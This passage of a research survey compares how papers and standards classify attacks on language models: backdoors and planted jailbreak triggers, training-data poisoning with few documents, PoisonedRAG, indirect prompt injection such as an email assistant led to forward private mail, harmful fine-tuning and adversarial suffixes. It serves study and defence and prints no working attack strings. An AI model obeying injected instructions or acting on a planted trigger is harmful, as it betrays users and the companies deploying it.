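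This is a sensible goal for a defender who only wants to remove dangerous features, but it ignores where those features came from. It also fits the language-model competition results from 2024 better than those from 2023. In 2024 the planted trigger was the most harmful known string on four of five models, whereas in 2023 most planted triggers were weaker than nearby strings. The comparison is loose because the competitions measured how strongly a finished model reacts to a string, while the definition above concerns what each training example adds.

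Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, seem at first to disagree, since they insist that backdoors and natural weaknesses are different things. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company returns a program that works well, and keeps a secret key. With the key bk, it can turn any application x into a nearly identical application x′ that gets the opposite decision:

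x′ = Activate(x; bk), with h(x′) = −h(x)

Here h is the delivered program, which answers +1 or −1. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell h from a program that an honest company would have trained. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that such backdoors exist under standard cryptographic assumptions. One construction adds a hidden check for a digital signature, so that the program misbehaves only on inputs that someone has signed with the key. A tester who can only run the program cannot practically find such an input. Another construction, for certain simple networks, stays undetectable even to a tester who inspects the weights and the training data.

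Goldwasser and colleagues then list four ways their backdoor differs from the small input changes that fool ordinary classifiers. Anyone can look for a natural weakness, but only someone with the key can use the backdoor. A malicious trainer can add a backdoor even to a training method that guarantees there are no natural weaknesses. The trainer can do this while following the prescribed method exactly, by tampering only with the method's random numbers. Finally, the backdoor can work with a much smaller change to the input than a natural weakness needs.

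Not all of these carry over to jailbreak triggers. The size of the change doesn't distinguish a planted trigger from a found suffix, because both can be a few tokens long. The trainer need not be malicious either, since Rando and Tramèr's attacker is an annotator who deceives the trainer. A fixed string is also hard to keep secret. Anyone who reads it in a log can add it to their own requests, and the second team in the 2024 competition worked one out without being told. Such a string lacks what Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability, which means that seeing the backdoor in use doesn't help an observer use it on a new input. Their signature-based construction has this property, but their construction that survives inspection lacks it because one fixed addition works on every input, much as a universal trigger does.

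The remaining differences are who created the weakness and who knew about it at the start. An annotator who planted a trigger can use it the day the model is released, without a search or access to the weights, while an outsider has to search for a suffix and may not find one that works well.

The two papers are therefore compatible. Goldwasser and colleagues describe differences in a weakness's history and in who can exploit it. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can determine that history from the data without further assumptions. The proofs about undetectable backdoors support this argument, since they describe programs that somebody has tampered with but that no efficient test can distinguish from untampered ones. Both papers concern classifiers, and neither proves anything about large language models, but a practical version of the same problem appeared in the competitions.

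A trigger's origin can sometimes show in a model's behaviour. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme on backdoors called TrojAI from 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes early language models that revealed their triggers. When a tester typed the first word of the trigger phrase, the model tended to supply the rest, because it had seen the phrase often while learning the backdoor and rarely anywhere else. The testers then changed how they planted triggers. A careful attacker can also avoid leaving at least some clues of this kind.

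How exactly a string has to match is a less useful clue to whether it was planted deliberately. In backdoor experiments, strings that look similar to the trigger usually fail to set off the planted behaviour, but Meade and colleagues cite work in which many attack strings found by search also stopped working after small changes to their characters.

### Traces inside the model

Reese and colleagues report that models often develop what they call natural trojans, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. They describe these as "blurring the line between a flawed model and a maliciously attacked one". The programme's most successful detection method was trigger inversion, which works backwards from bad behaviour to an input that causes it. This has the same difficulty with language models as in 2023, because the search may return a working string whether or not anybody planted one.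 Reese and colleagues consider detecting backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, along with completely removing a backdoor once someone has found it.

The programme's researchers also studied how poisoned language models process their triggers. In one of the five models from the 2024 competition, the planted trigger received a lot of attention, which is roughly the weight a model gives to each earlier word as it writes. In a second test, with versions of Google's Gemma 2, a trigger word received more attention in the model poisoned with that word than in a clean model or one poisoned with another word. This test used only five prompts for each trigger, and it requires already knowing the trigger. Although the chapter is about natural trojans, the researchers studied only planted ones and left the comparison between the two for later.

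Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* that a planted trigger may have little circuitry of its own. They studied three models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose makers had planted harmless triggers during pretraining, the first stage of training. A short Latin phrase made the models switch from English to French or German.

The researchers looked for the attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another, that mattered most to the switch. They ran the model on a fake trigger, replaced one head's activity with its average activity under the real trigger, and recorded how much likelier the model became to continue in the new language. They then did the same without any trigger, comparing English text with text that was already in French or German. This gave two lists of ten heads, A and B, whose overlap they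 measured as

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Three to six heads out of ten were on both lists, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43. The overlap expected by chance was below 0.01. The trigger seems to work largely by activating the parts of the model that already determine its language.

If jailbreak triggers work the same way, they would act on whatever the model already uses to refuse or comply, and an adversarial suffix might well act on the same parts. A detector that looks for something foreign inside the model could then miss the planted trigger, and one that monitors the refusal machinery would react to both strings without distinguishing them. This goes beyond the evidence, because Lasnier and colleagues say that harmful backdoors might need dedicated machinery, and neither they nor the TrojAI researchers ran the same analysis on an adversarial suffix.

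### How few documents can plant a backdoor

Rando and Tramèr's attacker had to work as an annotator, but an attacker who poisons pretraining data only has to publish text that a provider will collect. The main doubt about this approach used to be that larger models train on more text, so poisoning a fixed share of it would take more writing than an outsider could do.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, removed much of that doubt. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text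 as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The figure of a few hundred documents mentioned earlier comes from this study.

The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably damaged text, and by the end of training, the trigger raised the poisoned models' perplexity by more than 200.

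The trigger in that result made models produce gibberish rather than drop their refusals. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, when a model has no refusals to remove. They also planted a trigger for complying with harmful requests, but in fine-tuning data, where the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. These experiments don't show whether 250 web pages could plant a jailbreak trigger that outlasts a provider's later safety training.

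Later training may help the provider. In another experiment, the researchers planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text only. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They had only three cases to compare, so they drew no general rule.

The 250 documents and Rando and Tramèr's 5% are hard to compare because the first is a count, the second is a share, and they come from different stages of training with different goals. Rando and Tramèr varied the share within a single dataset, so their experiment can't show whether poisoning a larger dataset would take 5% of it or the same 2,100 or so comparisons. If the count is what matters there too, collecting more feedback does not by itself protect a provider.

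## How published taxonomies place the four cases

Standards bodies and surveys classify the four kinds of attack differently. NIST, the US standards agency, has an official but voluntary scheme, intended as a common vocabulary for later standards. The scheme, set out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes each attack by the stage at which it happens and by the attacker's goal, control and knowledge.

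### NIST's goals and capabilities

Attackers of generative systems have four possible goals in this scheme. An availability breakdown stops other people from using the system when they need it. An integrity violation makes the system produce what the attacker wants instead of what it was designed to produce. A privacy compromise exposes restricted information, such as a user's documents or the model's training data. Misuse enablement, the usual aim of a jailbreak, gets around limits the system's owner has placed on its use.

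The scheme also has four capabilities.

| Capability | What the attacker controls | Attacks that NIST links to it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Some or all of the training examples | Data poisoning |
| Query access | Requests to a working model | Prompt injection, prompt extraction, model extraction |
| Resource control | Documents, web pages and other material the model reads at run time | Indirect prompt injection |
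| Model control | The model's parameters, through a fine-tuning service or published weights | Model poisoning, fine-tuning circumvention |

A NIST diagram arranges attacks by goal and capability. It deliberately repeats some attacks under several goals, so NIST does not have to choose a single goal for a technique that can serve more than one. For example, an injected instruction can tie up a chatbot with a long, pointless task, make it summarise a source wrongly, or make it forward private email.

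NIST's scheme has a place for all four cases, although its own definitions don't always support the placement. Vassilev and colleagues put PoisonedRAG, the attack that made a system name Tim Cook as head of OpenAI, under indirect prompt injection, as a way to violate integrity. Zou and colleagues had denied that their attack was prompt injection, since the planted text contains no instructions. But NIST's glossary doesn't require instructions; it defines prompt injection as any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a trusted party's prompt. NIST also calls the PoisonedRAG technique "knowledge base poisoning", although its glossary limits poisoning attacks to those that interfere with training, which PoisonedRAG does not.

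This placement is defensible, but it leads defenders to some remedies that won't work. The defences Vassilev and colleagues suggest against indirect injection include filtering instructions out of third-party text and training models to respect a ranking of trust. Neither would stop a false statement that contains no instruction.

The taxonomy contradicts itself more plainly on injected jailbreaks. The glossary defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, meaning one carried out by the system's primary user. Yet Vassilev and colleagues also list jailbreaking as a technique for indirect injection, which a third party carries out. Under the glossary's definition, text on a web page can never be a jailbreak, because the person who planted it isn't the user. The definition is probably too narrow, since the researchers explain that an outsider can use much the same methods as a user. They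 also treat the injected version as an integrity violation, in which the attacker's instructions replace the system prompt. Their discussion of indirect injection lists availability, integrity and privacy as the attacker's goals but doesn't discuss misuse, so it provides little guidance on classifying a web page that gets a model to produce forbidden content.

The scheme classifies harmful fine-tuning as model control and explicitly includes fine-tuning through public interfaces. That is debatable, because the customer of such a service supplies examples but doesn't edit the parameters directly, which looks more like training data control. Still, the classification is useful because it separates this customer from an outsider who tampers with someone else's training file and has only training data control.

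The NIST scheme separates planted triggers from adversarial suffixes by the capabilities the attacker needs. Vassilev and colleagues cite Rando and Tramèr's attack on human feedback as an example of a planted word or phrase that acts as a universal jailbreak. Planting it requires control of training data, and using it requires query access. A suffix found by search requires only query access to the system under attack, and falls under direct prompting attacks. This distinction is sensible if the investigator knows the model's training history. The vocabulary is less helpful, because NIST, like Meade and colleagues, also uses "universal adversarial triggers" for strings that nobody planted.

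### What NIST's index leaves out

NIST also provides an index of attacks with an identifying number for each. The index has no entry under any heading for fine-tuning circumvention, which the diagram includes among the attacks that enable misuse. A company that logs incidents by NIST's numbers therefore has no number for an incident in which a customer uses fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals.

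The index lists only prompt injection under misuse. It puts backdoor poisoning under integrity and privacy, although the main text explains how a backdoor can work as a universal jailbreak. Someone who used the index to find every way of getting forbidden output from a model would miss both routes that go through training.

Another problem is that the index entry for prompt injection points to the section on direct prompting attacks, which covers more than injection. That section defines a direct prompting attack as any attack by the primary user, and direct prompt injection as only those attacks that add the user's instructions to more trusted ones. A jailbreak of a chatbot with no system prompt is therefore a direct prompting attack but not an injection. Willison had complained that NIST classified jailbreaking as a type of direct prompt injection. The definitions in the main text avoid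 this mistake, but the index repeats it by using "prompt injection" as the name for the whole group.

The index also lists supply chain attacks as a fifth heading beside the four attacker goals, though this heading describes where a compromised component came from. Its only entry is model poisoning, while the matching section of the text also covers data poisoning. These mismatches look like editing errors rather than a different view of how to sort attacks. They matter because a hurried reader is more likely to use a numbered list than a crowded diagram.

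### Surveys that draw the lines elsewhere

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang checked their survey against NIST's taxonomy and two schemes that security practitioners use, OWASP's Top 10 for language models and MITRE's ATLAS. They write that jailbreaking "can be a subclass or goal of prompt injection". The grandmother story can be a jailbreak without being an injection, so jailbreaking can't be a subclass of prompt injection. Treating jailbreaking as a goal of prompt injection fits the overlap that Damianakis and Psounis describe.

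The loose wording does little harm because Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also code each attack by what the attacker can do. They assign retrieval poisoning to attackers who control outside content, harmful fine-tuning to those who can supply tuning data or model updates, and suffix search to those who can send many queries and learn from the replies. The survey's families of attack still overlap. One table lists RAG poisoning separately from poisoning and backdoors, while another includes retrieval collections among the things a poisoning attack can corrupt.

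*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) defines poisoning much more narrowly, counting only attacks on training or fine-tuning. This excludes PoisonedRAG, which attacks models that have already finished training. The review covers 65 papers and records 34 traits of each, partly because researchers were using the same words for different things. "Stealthiness", for instance, could mean that a poisoned example was hard to spot or that the attacker had changed very little data.

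Their notation brings out a connection between planted triggers and harmful fine-tuning. If x is an input and y the answer that the model should learn, the attacker replaces the pair with

P(x, y) = (T(x), L(y))

where T adds the trigger and L changes the answer. Fendley and colleagues allow T to be the identity function, which leaves the input as it was. The training pair is then (x, L(y)), an ordinary request with a changed answer. The harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded have this form, since each joined an ordinary harmful request to an answer that a safety-trained model would refuse to give. In this notation, a backdoor and the plain removal of refusals differ only in whether T does anything.

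Fendley and colleagues also separate data poisoning, where the attacker supplies data and the victim trains the model, from model poisoning, where the attacker alters the training procedure and hands over the finished model. Under this distinction, a customer who uploads harmful examples to a fine-tuning service commits data poisoning, and the provider is the victim. NIST classifies the same attack under model control. Attacks through reinforcement fine-tuning are even harder to classify, because the customer changes part of the training procedure, by writing the scoring rule, as well as the data.

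*Guarding the Guardrails* classifies data poisoning as a family of jailbreaks, but the disagreement over this is mostly about terminology. The paper uses the term for three kinds of attack that corrupt the model's context rather than its training set: requests that escalate over several turns, prompts packed with examples of a model complying, and false facts or biased premises inserted into the conversation. Its taxonomy is based partly on a contest in which 48 students attacked Minerva 7B, a small Italian model. The "data poisoning" attacks succeeded in 34 of 198 conversations (17.2%), the highest rate of the seven families. None of these attacks changed the model's training data, so the figure does not measure how well training-data poisoning works.

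The same taxonomy puts adversarial suffixes in two categories. The obfuscation family includes short strings that reliably set off unsafe behaviour, whether a person or a search found them. But when students relied mainly on a string that earlier research had already optimised, the researchers recorded it separately as an "automatic attack", a label based on how the string was found rather than how it works. Those strings were the most successful, working in 12 of 51 conversations.

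Some surveys keep the categories apart by consistently sorting attacks on one property. In its chapter on image generators, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* has separate headings for jailbreaks and for poisoning and backdoors. It puts an attack in which an emoji in the prompt brings out hidden content under backdoors, because the attacker had tampered with the model beforehand. Someone who saw only the prompt and the picture might well have filed it under jailbreaks.

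### A grid built from 932 papers

*Talk is (Not) Cheap*, a paper by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract every named attack from 932 papers in a public database of research on language model attacks. The researchers merged the resulting 6,366 mentions into 2,521 distinct attacks, because papers use different names for the same attack. One well-known method of searching for suffixes appeared under 29 names in 376 papers.

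They then sorted the attacks into a taxonomy with 507 entries, of which 430 are types of attack and 77 are methods for generating attacks. The researchers added 106 of the entries themselves as placeholders for attacks that no paper in the collection mentioned but that they knew from elsewhere or thought possible.

Each entry also goes into one cell of a grid, according to its target and technique. The targets come from STRIDE, an older scheme for analysing threats to software. The researchers define each technique by the defence that would stop it. Instructional attacks would fail against a model that always followed the right instructions, obfuscation would fail against one that could decode every encoding, and indirect injection would fail against one that always kept the privileges of the system, the user and outside data separate. Cross-modal attacks use images, sound or video, and attacks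 on model internals interfere with the model's workings as it runs.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion and deception | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment bypass | 78 | 108 | 125 | 53 | 0 | 13 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 | 0 |
| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

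An adversarial suffix counts as a safety bypass by obfuscation. Planted triggers and harmful fine-tuning have no cell in the grid, because the researchers left out attacks on training. They had found 414 of these in the same papers and released the list separately. This scope is a little inconsistent, because the grid includes attacks that switch off a model's refusals by altering its internal activity while it runs but excludes fine-tuning, which can remove the same refusals permanently.

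PoisonedRAG doesn't fit well either. A wrong answer about who runs OpenAI doesn't break a safety rule, hijack a tool, leak information or stop the system from working. NIST would call it an integrity violation, but the grid has no general target for those. The indirect injection column is doubtful too, since the false passage contains no instructions. An expert checked 13 papers by hand and found that the software had identified 76 of the 85 attacks described in them. PoisonedRAG was among the nine it missed. The researchers attribute the misses to those attacks being less well known.

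#### How far the coders agreed

Two experts independently coded the same 115 attacks. They chose the same cell for 86.1% of them and the same entry for 70.4%. To allow for agreement by luck, the researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder used each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.84 for cells and 0.70 for entries. The main text puts the 86.1% for cells next to the kappa of 0.70 for entries, which makes agreement on cells look weaker than it was.

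These are good results for such a fine division, and in more than half of the 34 disagreements about entries, the coders still chose the same cell. The rest were concentrated where the categories are hard to separate. The coders disagreed about the cell for 6 of the 15 information disclosure attacks. One of these attacks extracted documents from a RAG system, which could count as either hijacking or exfiltration.

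The choice of model made a moderate difference. A language model had done about 95% of the original sorting, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 sort 200 attacks again. It chose the same target for 94.5% of them but the same cell for only 80.5%. Most disagreements were about technique, often whether an attack worked by persuasion or obfuscation.

### Why the grid has no injected jailbreaks

The grid has no entries in the cell for safety bypass by indirect injection, where a web page gets a model to produce forbidden content. The researchers compared the grid with six public benchmarks, and none tests this combination. HarmBench tests safety bypass by four techniques, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test indirect injection for hijacking tools and stealing data. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add nothing to the coverage of the other three. Together, the six benchmarks cover at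 most 6 of the grid's 24 cells.

The researchers say the cell is empty because it is compound, meaning that an injected jailbreak has to defeat two defences. They add that the known attacks of this kind usually hide a persuasive or disguised message inside the injected text. They also attribute the lack of tests to the cell being compound, since benchmarks tend to test one technique at a time.

The first half of this explanation is right and matches the two failures that Brodt and colleagues describe. But it explains why the attack is harder, not why the count is zero. Pandora and Poisoned LangChain combined planted documents with forbidden output in 2024, and in 2025 NIST listed jailbreaking as a technique for indirect injection. The researchers acknowledge that such attacks exist. They also wrote 106 placeholder entries for attacks that none of their papers mentioned, and could have written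 one for this cell.

The coding rule is a more likely cause. Each entry gets exactly one technique, so a persuasive message hidden in a web page has to count as either persuasion or injection. If it counts as persuasion, it joins the 108 entries in the neighbouring cell, and the record doesn't show that it came through a web page. The grid would then contain no injected jailbreaks even if researchers had published many.

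Two other empty cells support this reading. The grid has no entries for stealing information by indirect injection. The researchers call this a gap in the literature, but in their own audit they list two benchmarks as covering that cell. InjecAgent has 544 data-stealing cases out of 1,054, and NIST describes a published attack in which an injected instruction makes an email assistant forward messages to the attacker.

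The mismatch probably arose because the researchers coded attacks and benchmarks differently. They placed the two agent benchmarks according to the attacker's goal, so a test of data theft counted as exfiltration. For attacks, their rule was that anything requiring the model to act, rather than just write, counted as hijacking. The rule was meant to separate hijacking from safety bypass, but the coders also used it to settle disagreements about information disclosure. Forwarding an email is an action, so stealing data that way could count as exfiltration in a benchmark and as hijacking in the taxonomy.

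The researchers admit that the cell for disrupting a service through images, sound or video is empty for a similar reason. Their papers included such attacks, among them altered videos that made a model write more than 200 times as much text as usual, but these were classified in adjacent cells. At least three of the five empty cells therefore describe attacks that people have carried out.

Missing papers could also have contributed. When the researchers checked another survey's reference list, they found that their collection had only 8 of its 26 relevant attack papers, although they report that the taxonomy already covered the techniques in the other 18. The high agreement between coders isn't evidence against the coding explanation, because coders who apply the same rule will put an attack in the same wrong cell.

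The finding about benchmarks is more secure because it comes from each benchmark's documentation and doesn't depend on how the paper sorted its entries. The paper says the three main benchmarks have no cells in common, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover exactly the same two, and only HarmBench shares none with the others. HarmBench measures forbidden output from a user's prompts, while the other two measure what injected text makes an agent do. None of the three measures forbidden output from injected text.

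### The four cases side by side

The table below splits the fourth case into planted triggers and adversarial suffixes, because most schemes treat them differently. Entries marked "inferred" are based on the researchers' definitions, as they did not place those attacks themselves.

| Scheme | Poisoned retrieval document | Injected jailbreak | Harmful fine-tuning | Planted trigger | Adversarial suffix |
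|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection, although the glossary limits jailbreaks to users | Model control, with no index entry | Backdoor poisoning that acts as a jailbreak | Direct prompting attack |
| Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | RAG poisoning, and also poisoning in general | Injection with a jailbreak as its goal (inferred) | Attack on post-training | Poisoning or backdoor | Jailbreak at the prompting stage |
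| Fendley and colleagues | Outside the scope (inferred) | Outside the scope (inferred) | Data poisoning without a trigger (inferred) | Data or model poisoning | Outside the scope (inferred) |
| *Guarding the Guardrails* | No clear family (inferred) | Obfuscation, if the user uploads the file (inferred) | Outside the scope (inferred) | Outside the scope (inferred) | Obfuscation or "automatic attack" |
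| *Talk is (Not) Cheap* | No clear cell (inferred) | A cell with no entries | Outside the scope | Outside the scope | Safety bypass by obfuscation |

The schemes agree most about the adversarial suffix. Every scheme that covers it treats it as something a user does to a finished model to break a rule. They agree least about the poisoned document. NIST classes it as an injection, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang class it as a kind of poisoning, and it falls outside the definition of poisoning that Fendley and colleagues use.

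Most of the gaps come from reasonable decisions about scope. A review of training attacks needs different evidence from a review of prompts, and few teams can do both well. But some attacks span both training and use. A survey limited to use leaves out how a trigger is planted, while one limited to training may barely cover who can type the trigger and what they get from it. Jailbreak-tuning is hard to place for the same reason. NIST's taxonomy can record it as model control plus query access, but a grid with one cell per attack would have to omit one of the two.

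Only one of the five schemes, by Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, covers the accidental loss of refusals. They define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or set off by accident, and they name harmless tuning for a specialist field as one cause of weakened safety. NIST excludes failures that involve no attacker, and the other attack taxonomies do the same in effect.

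## Describing attacks by access point and harmed party

A dimensional scheme records several independent properties of an attack instead of placing it under one heading. NIST partly does this by listing goals and capabilities separately. The approach predates large language models, and researchers developed it in some detail for spam filters.

### Three axes for attacks on spam filters

In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) use three axes with two values each to classify attacks on programs that learn to separate harmful input from harmless input.

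| Axis | One value | The other value |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative: the attacker changes the training data | Exploratory: the attacker leaves training alone and exploits mistakes the finished program makes |
| Security violation | Integrity: harmful input gets through | Availability: the program blocks so much harmless input that people can't use the service |
| Specificity | Targeted: the attacker cares about one particular input | Indiscriminate: any input from a wide class will do |

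The three axes have two values each, which gives eight classes. For example, a spammer might send harmless messages built from the words of a later advertisement. If the filter retrains on them, it learns to treat those words as innocent and lets the advertisement through. This is a causative attack on integrity. A merchant who trains the filter to block a competitor's mail also makes a causative attack, but on availability.

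Barreno and colleagues allowed a published attack to belong to more than one class. In their table of earlier research, a 1993 mathematical result on malicious errors in training data appears in all four causative classes. They also warn that each axis, especially specificity, is "a spectrum of choices".

A year later, three of the four researchers and two others published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which has the same title as NIST's later taxonomy. They added privacy as a third kind of security violation, in which attackers use a program's responses to learn confidential information. This increased the number of classes from eight to 12 without changing the original eight. Adding a name to a list of attack names is usually messier, because the new name may overlap with several old ones.

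The 2010 paper also models an attack as a game, which turns out to suit backdoors well. The defender chooses a learning method H. In a causative attack, the attacker then chooses two procedures: A_T, which shapes the training data, and A_E, which shapes the inputs the finished program will face. The game then runs in this order:

1. A_T determines a distribution P_T, and the training set X is drawn from it.
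2. Training produces the program f = H(X).
3. A_E(X, f) determines a distribution P_E, and the test inputs E are drawn from it.
4. The defender's total cost is Σ C(x, f(x), y), summed over the inputs x in E and their correct labels y.

In an exploratory attack, the attacker can act only after training, through A_E. In a causative attack, the attacker can act both before and after training, for example by planting a trigger and later typing it.

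The three axes don't transfer directly to language models. "Integrity" and "availability" refer here to a filter's two kinds of error, and a chatbot can go wrong in many more ways. The influence axis also has no good place for documents that a model reads at run time. Under the 2010 definition, planting a false passage in a RAG collection is exploratory because it doesn't affect training. That puts it in the same category as rewording spam to get past a filter, although the attacker has corrupted stored data and is waiting for someone else to ask about the passage's subject.

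### Entry points and victims in language model systems

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by entry point, from the least access to the most. An attacker may control only what a user types into an application, or may also have access to the programming interface, the material the model reads in context, the model's internal activity as it runs, or its training. The researchers argue that grouping attacks by type of risk suits policymakers, while grouping them by entry point helps practitioners find where a system is weak.

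Describing attacks by access point solves some of the problems with naming. Verma and colleagues put PoisonedRAG and Poisoned LangChain together under "infusion", their term for attacks through in-context data, so they don't have to decide whether a planted document is injection or poisoning. They class backdoors and fine-tuning that removes refusals as training-time attacks. They classify an attack with planning and execution phases by the higher level of access that either phase requires.

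That rule puts each backdoor in a single category but leaves out the person who later types the trigger, who may have had no influence over training. Verma and colleagues also overstate what attackers in the training category need. They say these attackers have the model's weights, the training procedure and enough computing power, and are therefore likely to be insiders or state agencies. Yet they include fine-tuning through commercial services in this category, and Qi and colleagues used such a service to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than $0.20.

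Adversarial suffixes appear in two of their categories, programming interface access and training-time attacks. This is because an attacker can use an open model's weights to search for a suffix, then try it on a closed model through its ordinary interface. Listing a single level of access for such an attack doesn't show which model's weights the attacker had.

*A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2023) classifies attacks by whether they target the user, the model or a third party, and by whether they compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. In one attack on a user, the attacker changes a lawyer's request for real precedents into a request for fictional cases before it reaches the model. This resembles the tampered question in PIDP-Attack, which fitted neither direct nor indirect injection.

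The target of an attack and the party it harms can differ. Derner and colleagues list prompt injection as an attack on the model, but when an email assistant forwards private mail to a stranger, the mail's owner bears the loss. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) has the same problem, since it treats the model as the victim of a jailbreak and the user as the victim of misleading output. It adds that agents introduce a third possible source or victim, the environment they reach through tools. A record of harm should name the people or companies who bear the loss when the model fails.

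### Twelve cells

The grid below has 12 cells, one for each combination of four access points and three harmed parties. Its placements are inferences from how researchers described each attack, and the grid is not a published scheme. An attack appears more than once if it directly damages more than one party. Almost any attack that becomes public hurts the provider's reputation, so the middle column includes only attacks that break a company's own rules or damage its product or business.

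| Access point | User harmed | Deploying company or provider harmed | Outsiders harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A question altered on its way to the system | The translation app's pirate poem; the grandmother story; fake reasoning typed into a chat; an adversarial suffix; a planted jailbreak trigger, when someone types it | The same jailbreaks, when the answer helps someone hurt others |
| Run-time content | A stranger's instruction to an email assistant; the false chief executive; a web page that carries a jailbreak; a false claim or instruction in an agent's memory | A file or custom chatbot that someone prepares to get forbidden text | A false bankruptcy claim; praise for an invented product that displaces real ones; a self-planted file, when the answer helps someone hurt others |
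| Training data | Nonsense after a rare phrase; a false page that a later model learns from; a customer's fine-tuning file altered by a supplier | A customer's removal of refusals, including by jailbreak-tuning; the altered file again; the planting of a jailbreak trigger | A customer's tuned model, when its answers help someone hurt others |
| Weights | An open model altered to put advertisements in its answers | A loan program delivered with a secret key | A downloaded model whose refusals someone has trained away |

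The weights row contains attackers who change a model directly. The advertising example comes from *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* (2025), and the loan program is the classifier Goldwasser and colleagues describe. Some attacks in the table belong in two rows. In PIDP-Attack, the attacker also plants passages in the collection, and jailbreak-tuning requires a jailbreak in the later prompt. Harmless Wikipedia paragraphs and harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, but the table omits them because they involve no attacker.

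The grid separates attacks that the usual names tend to merge. A customer who fine-tunes away a model's refusals gets the same forbidden answers as someone who jailbreaks it with the grandmother story. Both attacks break the provider's rules, so they are in the same column, but they are in different rows because only the customer has changed the model.

The other pair is in the same row but different columns. "Indirect jailbreak" covers both a file the user plants, as in Pandora, and a document an outsider plants, so the term does not show whether the user is the attacker or the victim.

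### Where the grid fails

The grid is too coarse in the cell for users harmed through run-time content. That cell contains both the false passage about Tim Cook and the email that orders an assistant to forward its owner's messages. A detector built to find orders would probably miss the false passage, so a defender who knew only the cell could easily choose the wrong defence.

The middle column also combines providers with their customers, the deploying companies, although the two have different interests. A customer who uploads harmful examples is the attacker and the provider is harmed, but when a supplier slips harmful examples into the customer's file, the customer is one of the victims. The grid puts both attacks in the same cell. Splitting the column would separate these two attacks and give the grid 16 cells.

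Adding cells to the table wouldn't help classify a planted jailbreak trigger, which belongs in the training row when someone plants it and in the prompt row when someone types it. Counting these as two attacks would be misleading, because neither step works without the other. Verma and colleagues choose the row with the higher access, which leaves out half of the description.

Harmful fine-tuning through a public service has a similar problem within a single step. NIST classifies it by the weights that change, while the grid classifies it by the data the customer supplies. Both choices are reasonable, because "access point" can mean where the attacker acts or which part of the system changes. These are usually the same, but they differ here.

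*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) offers a partial remedy by separately recording how an attack arrives and what persists afterwards. Delivery is either direct, from the user, or indirect, through content the system reads. The persistence field has values such as none, memory, configuration file, document collection and fine-tuning. A note planted in an agent's memory can then be classified as an indirect injection that persists in memory, so it doesn't need a new category.

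The separation is useful, but the scheme is for prompt injection, and its delivery field doesn't suit training attacks. A fine-tuning customer who uploads a file of examples isn't typing into a chat, and the model doesn't retrieve the file while answering, so neither "direct" nor "indirect" accurately describes the delivery. "Fine-tuning" is still a sensible value for what persists.

### Adding what the payload does

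A third axis, for payload, could record whether the attacker's text or data instructs the model, misinforms it or defeats its refusals. This axis would separate three attacks that share a cell in the grid. The order to the email assistant instructs the model, the passage about Tim Cook misinforms it, and a web page that asks for weapon-making directions and carries a jailbreak both instructs it and defeats its refusals.

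The page with the jailbreak needs two of the three values, and so does CorruptRAG's text, which both misinforms the model and steers it. If coders had to choose one value for each attack, their records could leave out injected jailbreaks, as the grid from *Talk is (Not) Cheap* did. It is better to ask three yes-or-no questions about each payload.

Asking separate questions also avoids a flaw in the axis. "Instructs" and "misinforms" describe how text works on the model, while "defeats refusals" describes which protection fails. Treating them as mutually exclusive values would repeat, on a smaller scale, the mistake behind the original three categories. If they are separate questions, the answer to all three can be yes.

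Damianakis and Psounis have evidence that combinations are normal. They apply their six classes to pieces of an injection's text, so one injection can carry several. In 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks, the median template used two classes, and 38.3% used just one. Their classes are finer than the three payload values, so the figures don't carry over exactly, but they suggest that a single payload label would often lose information.

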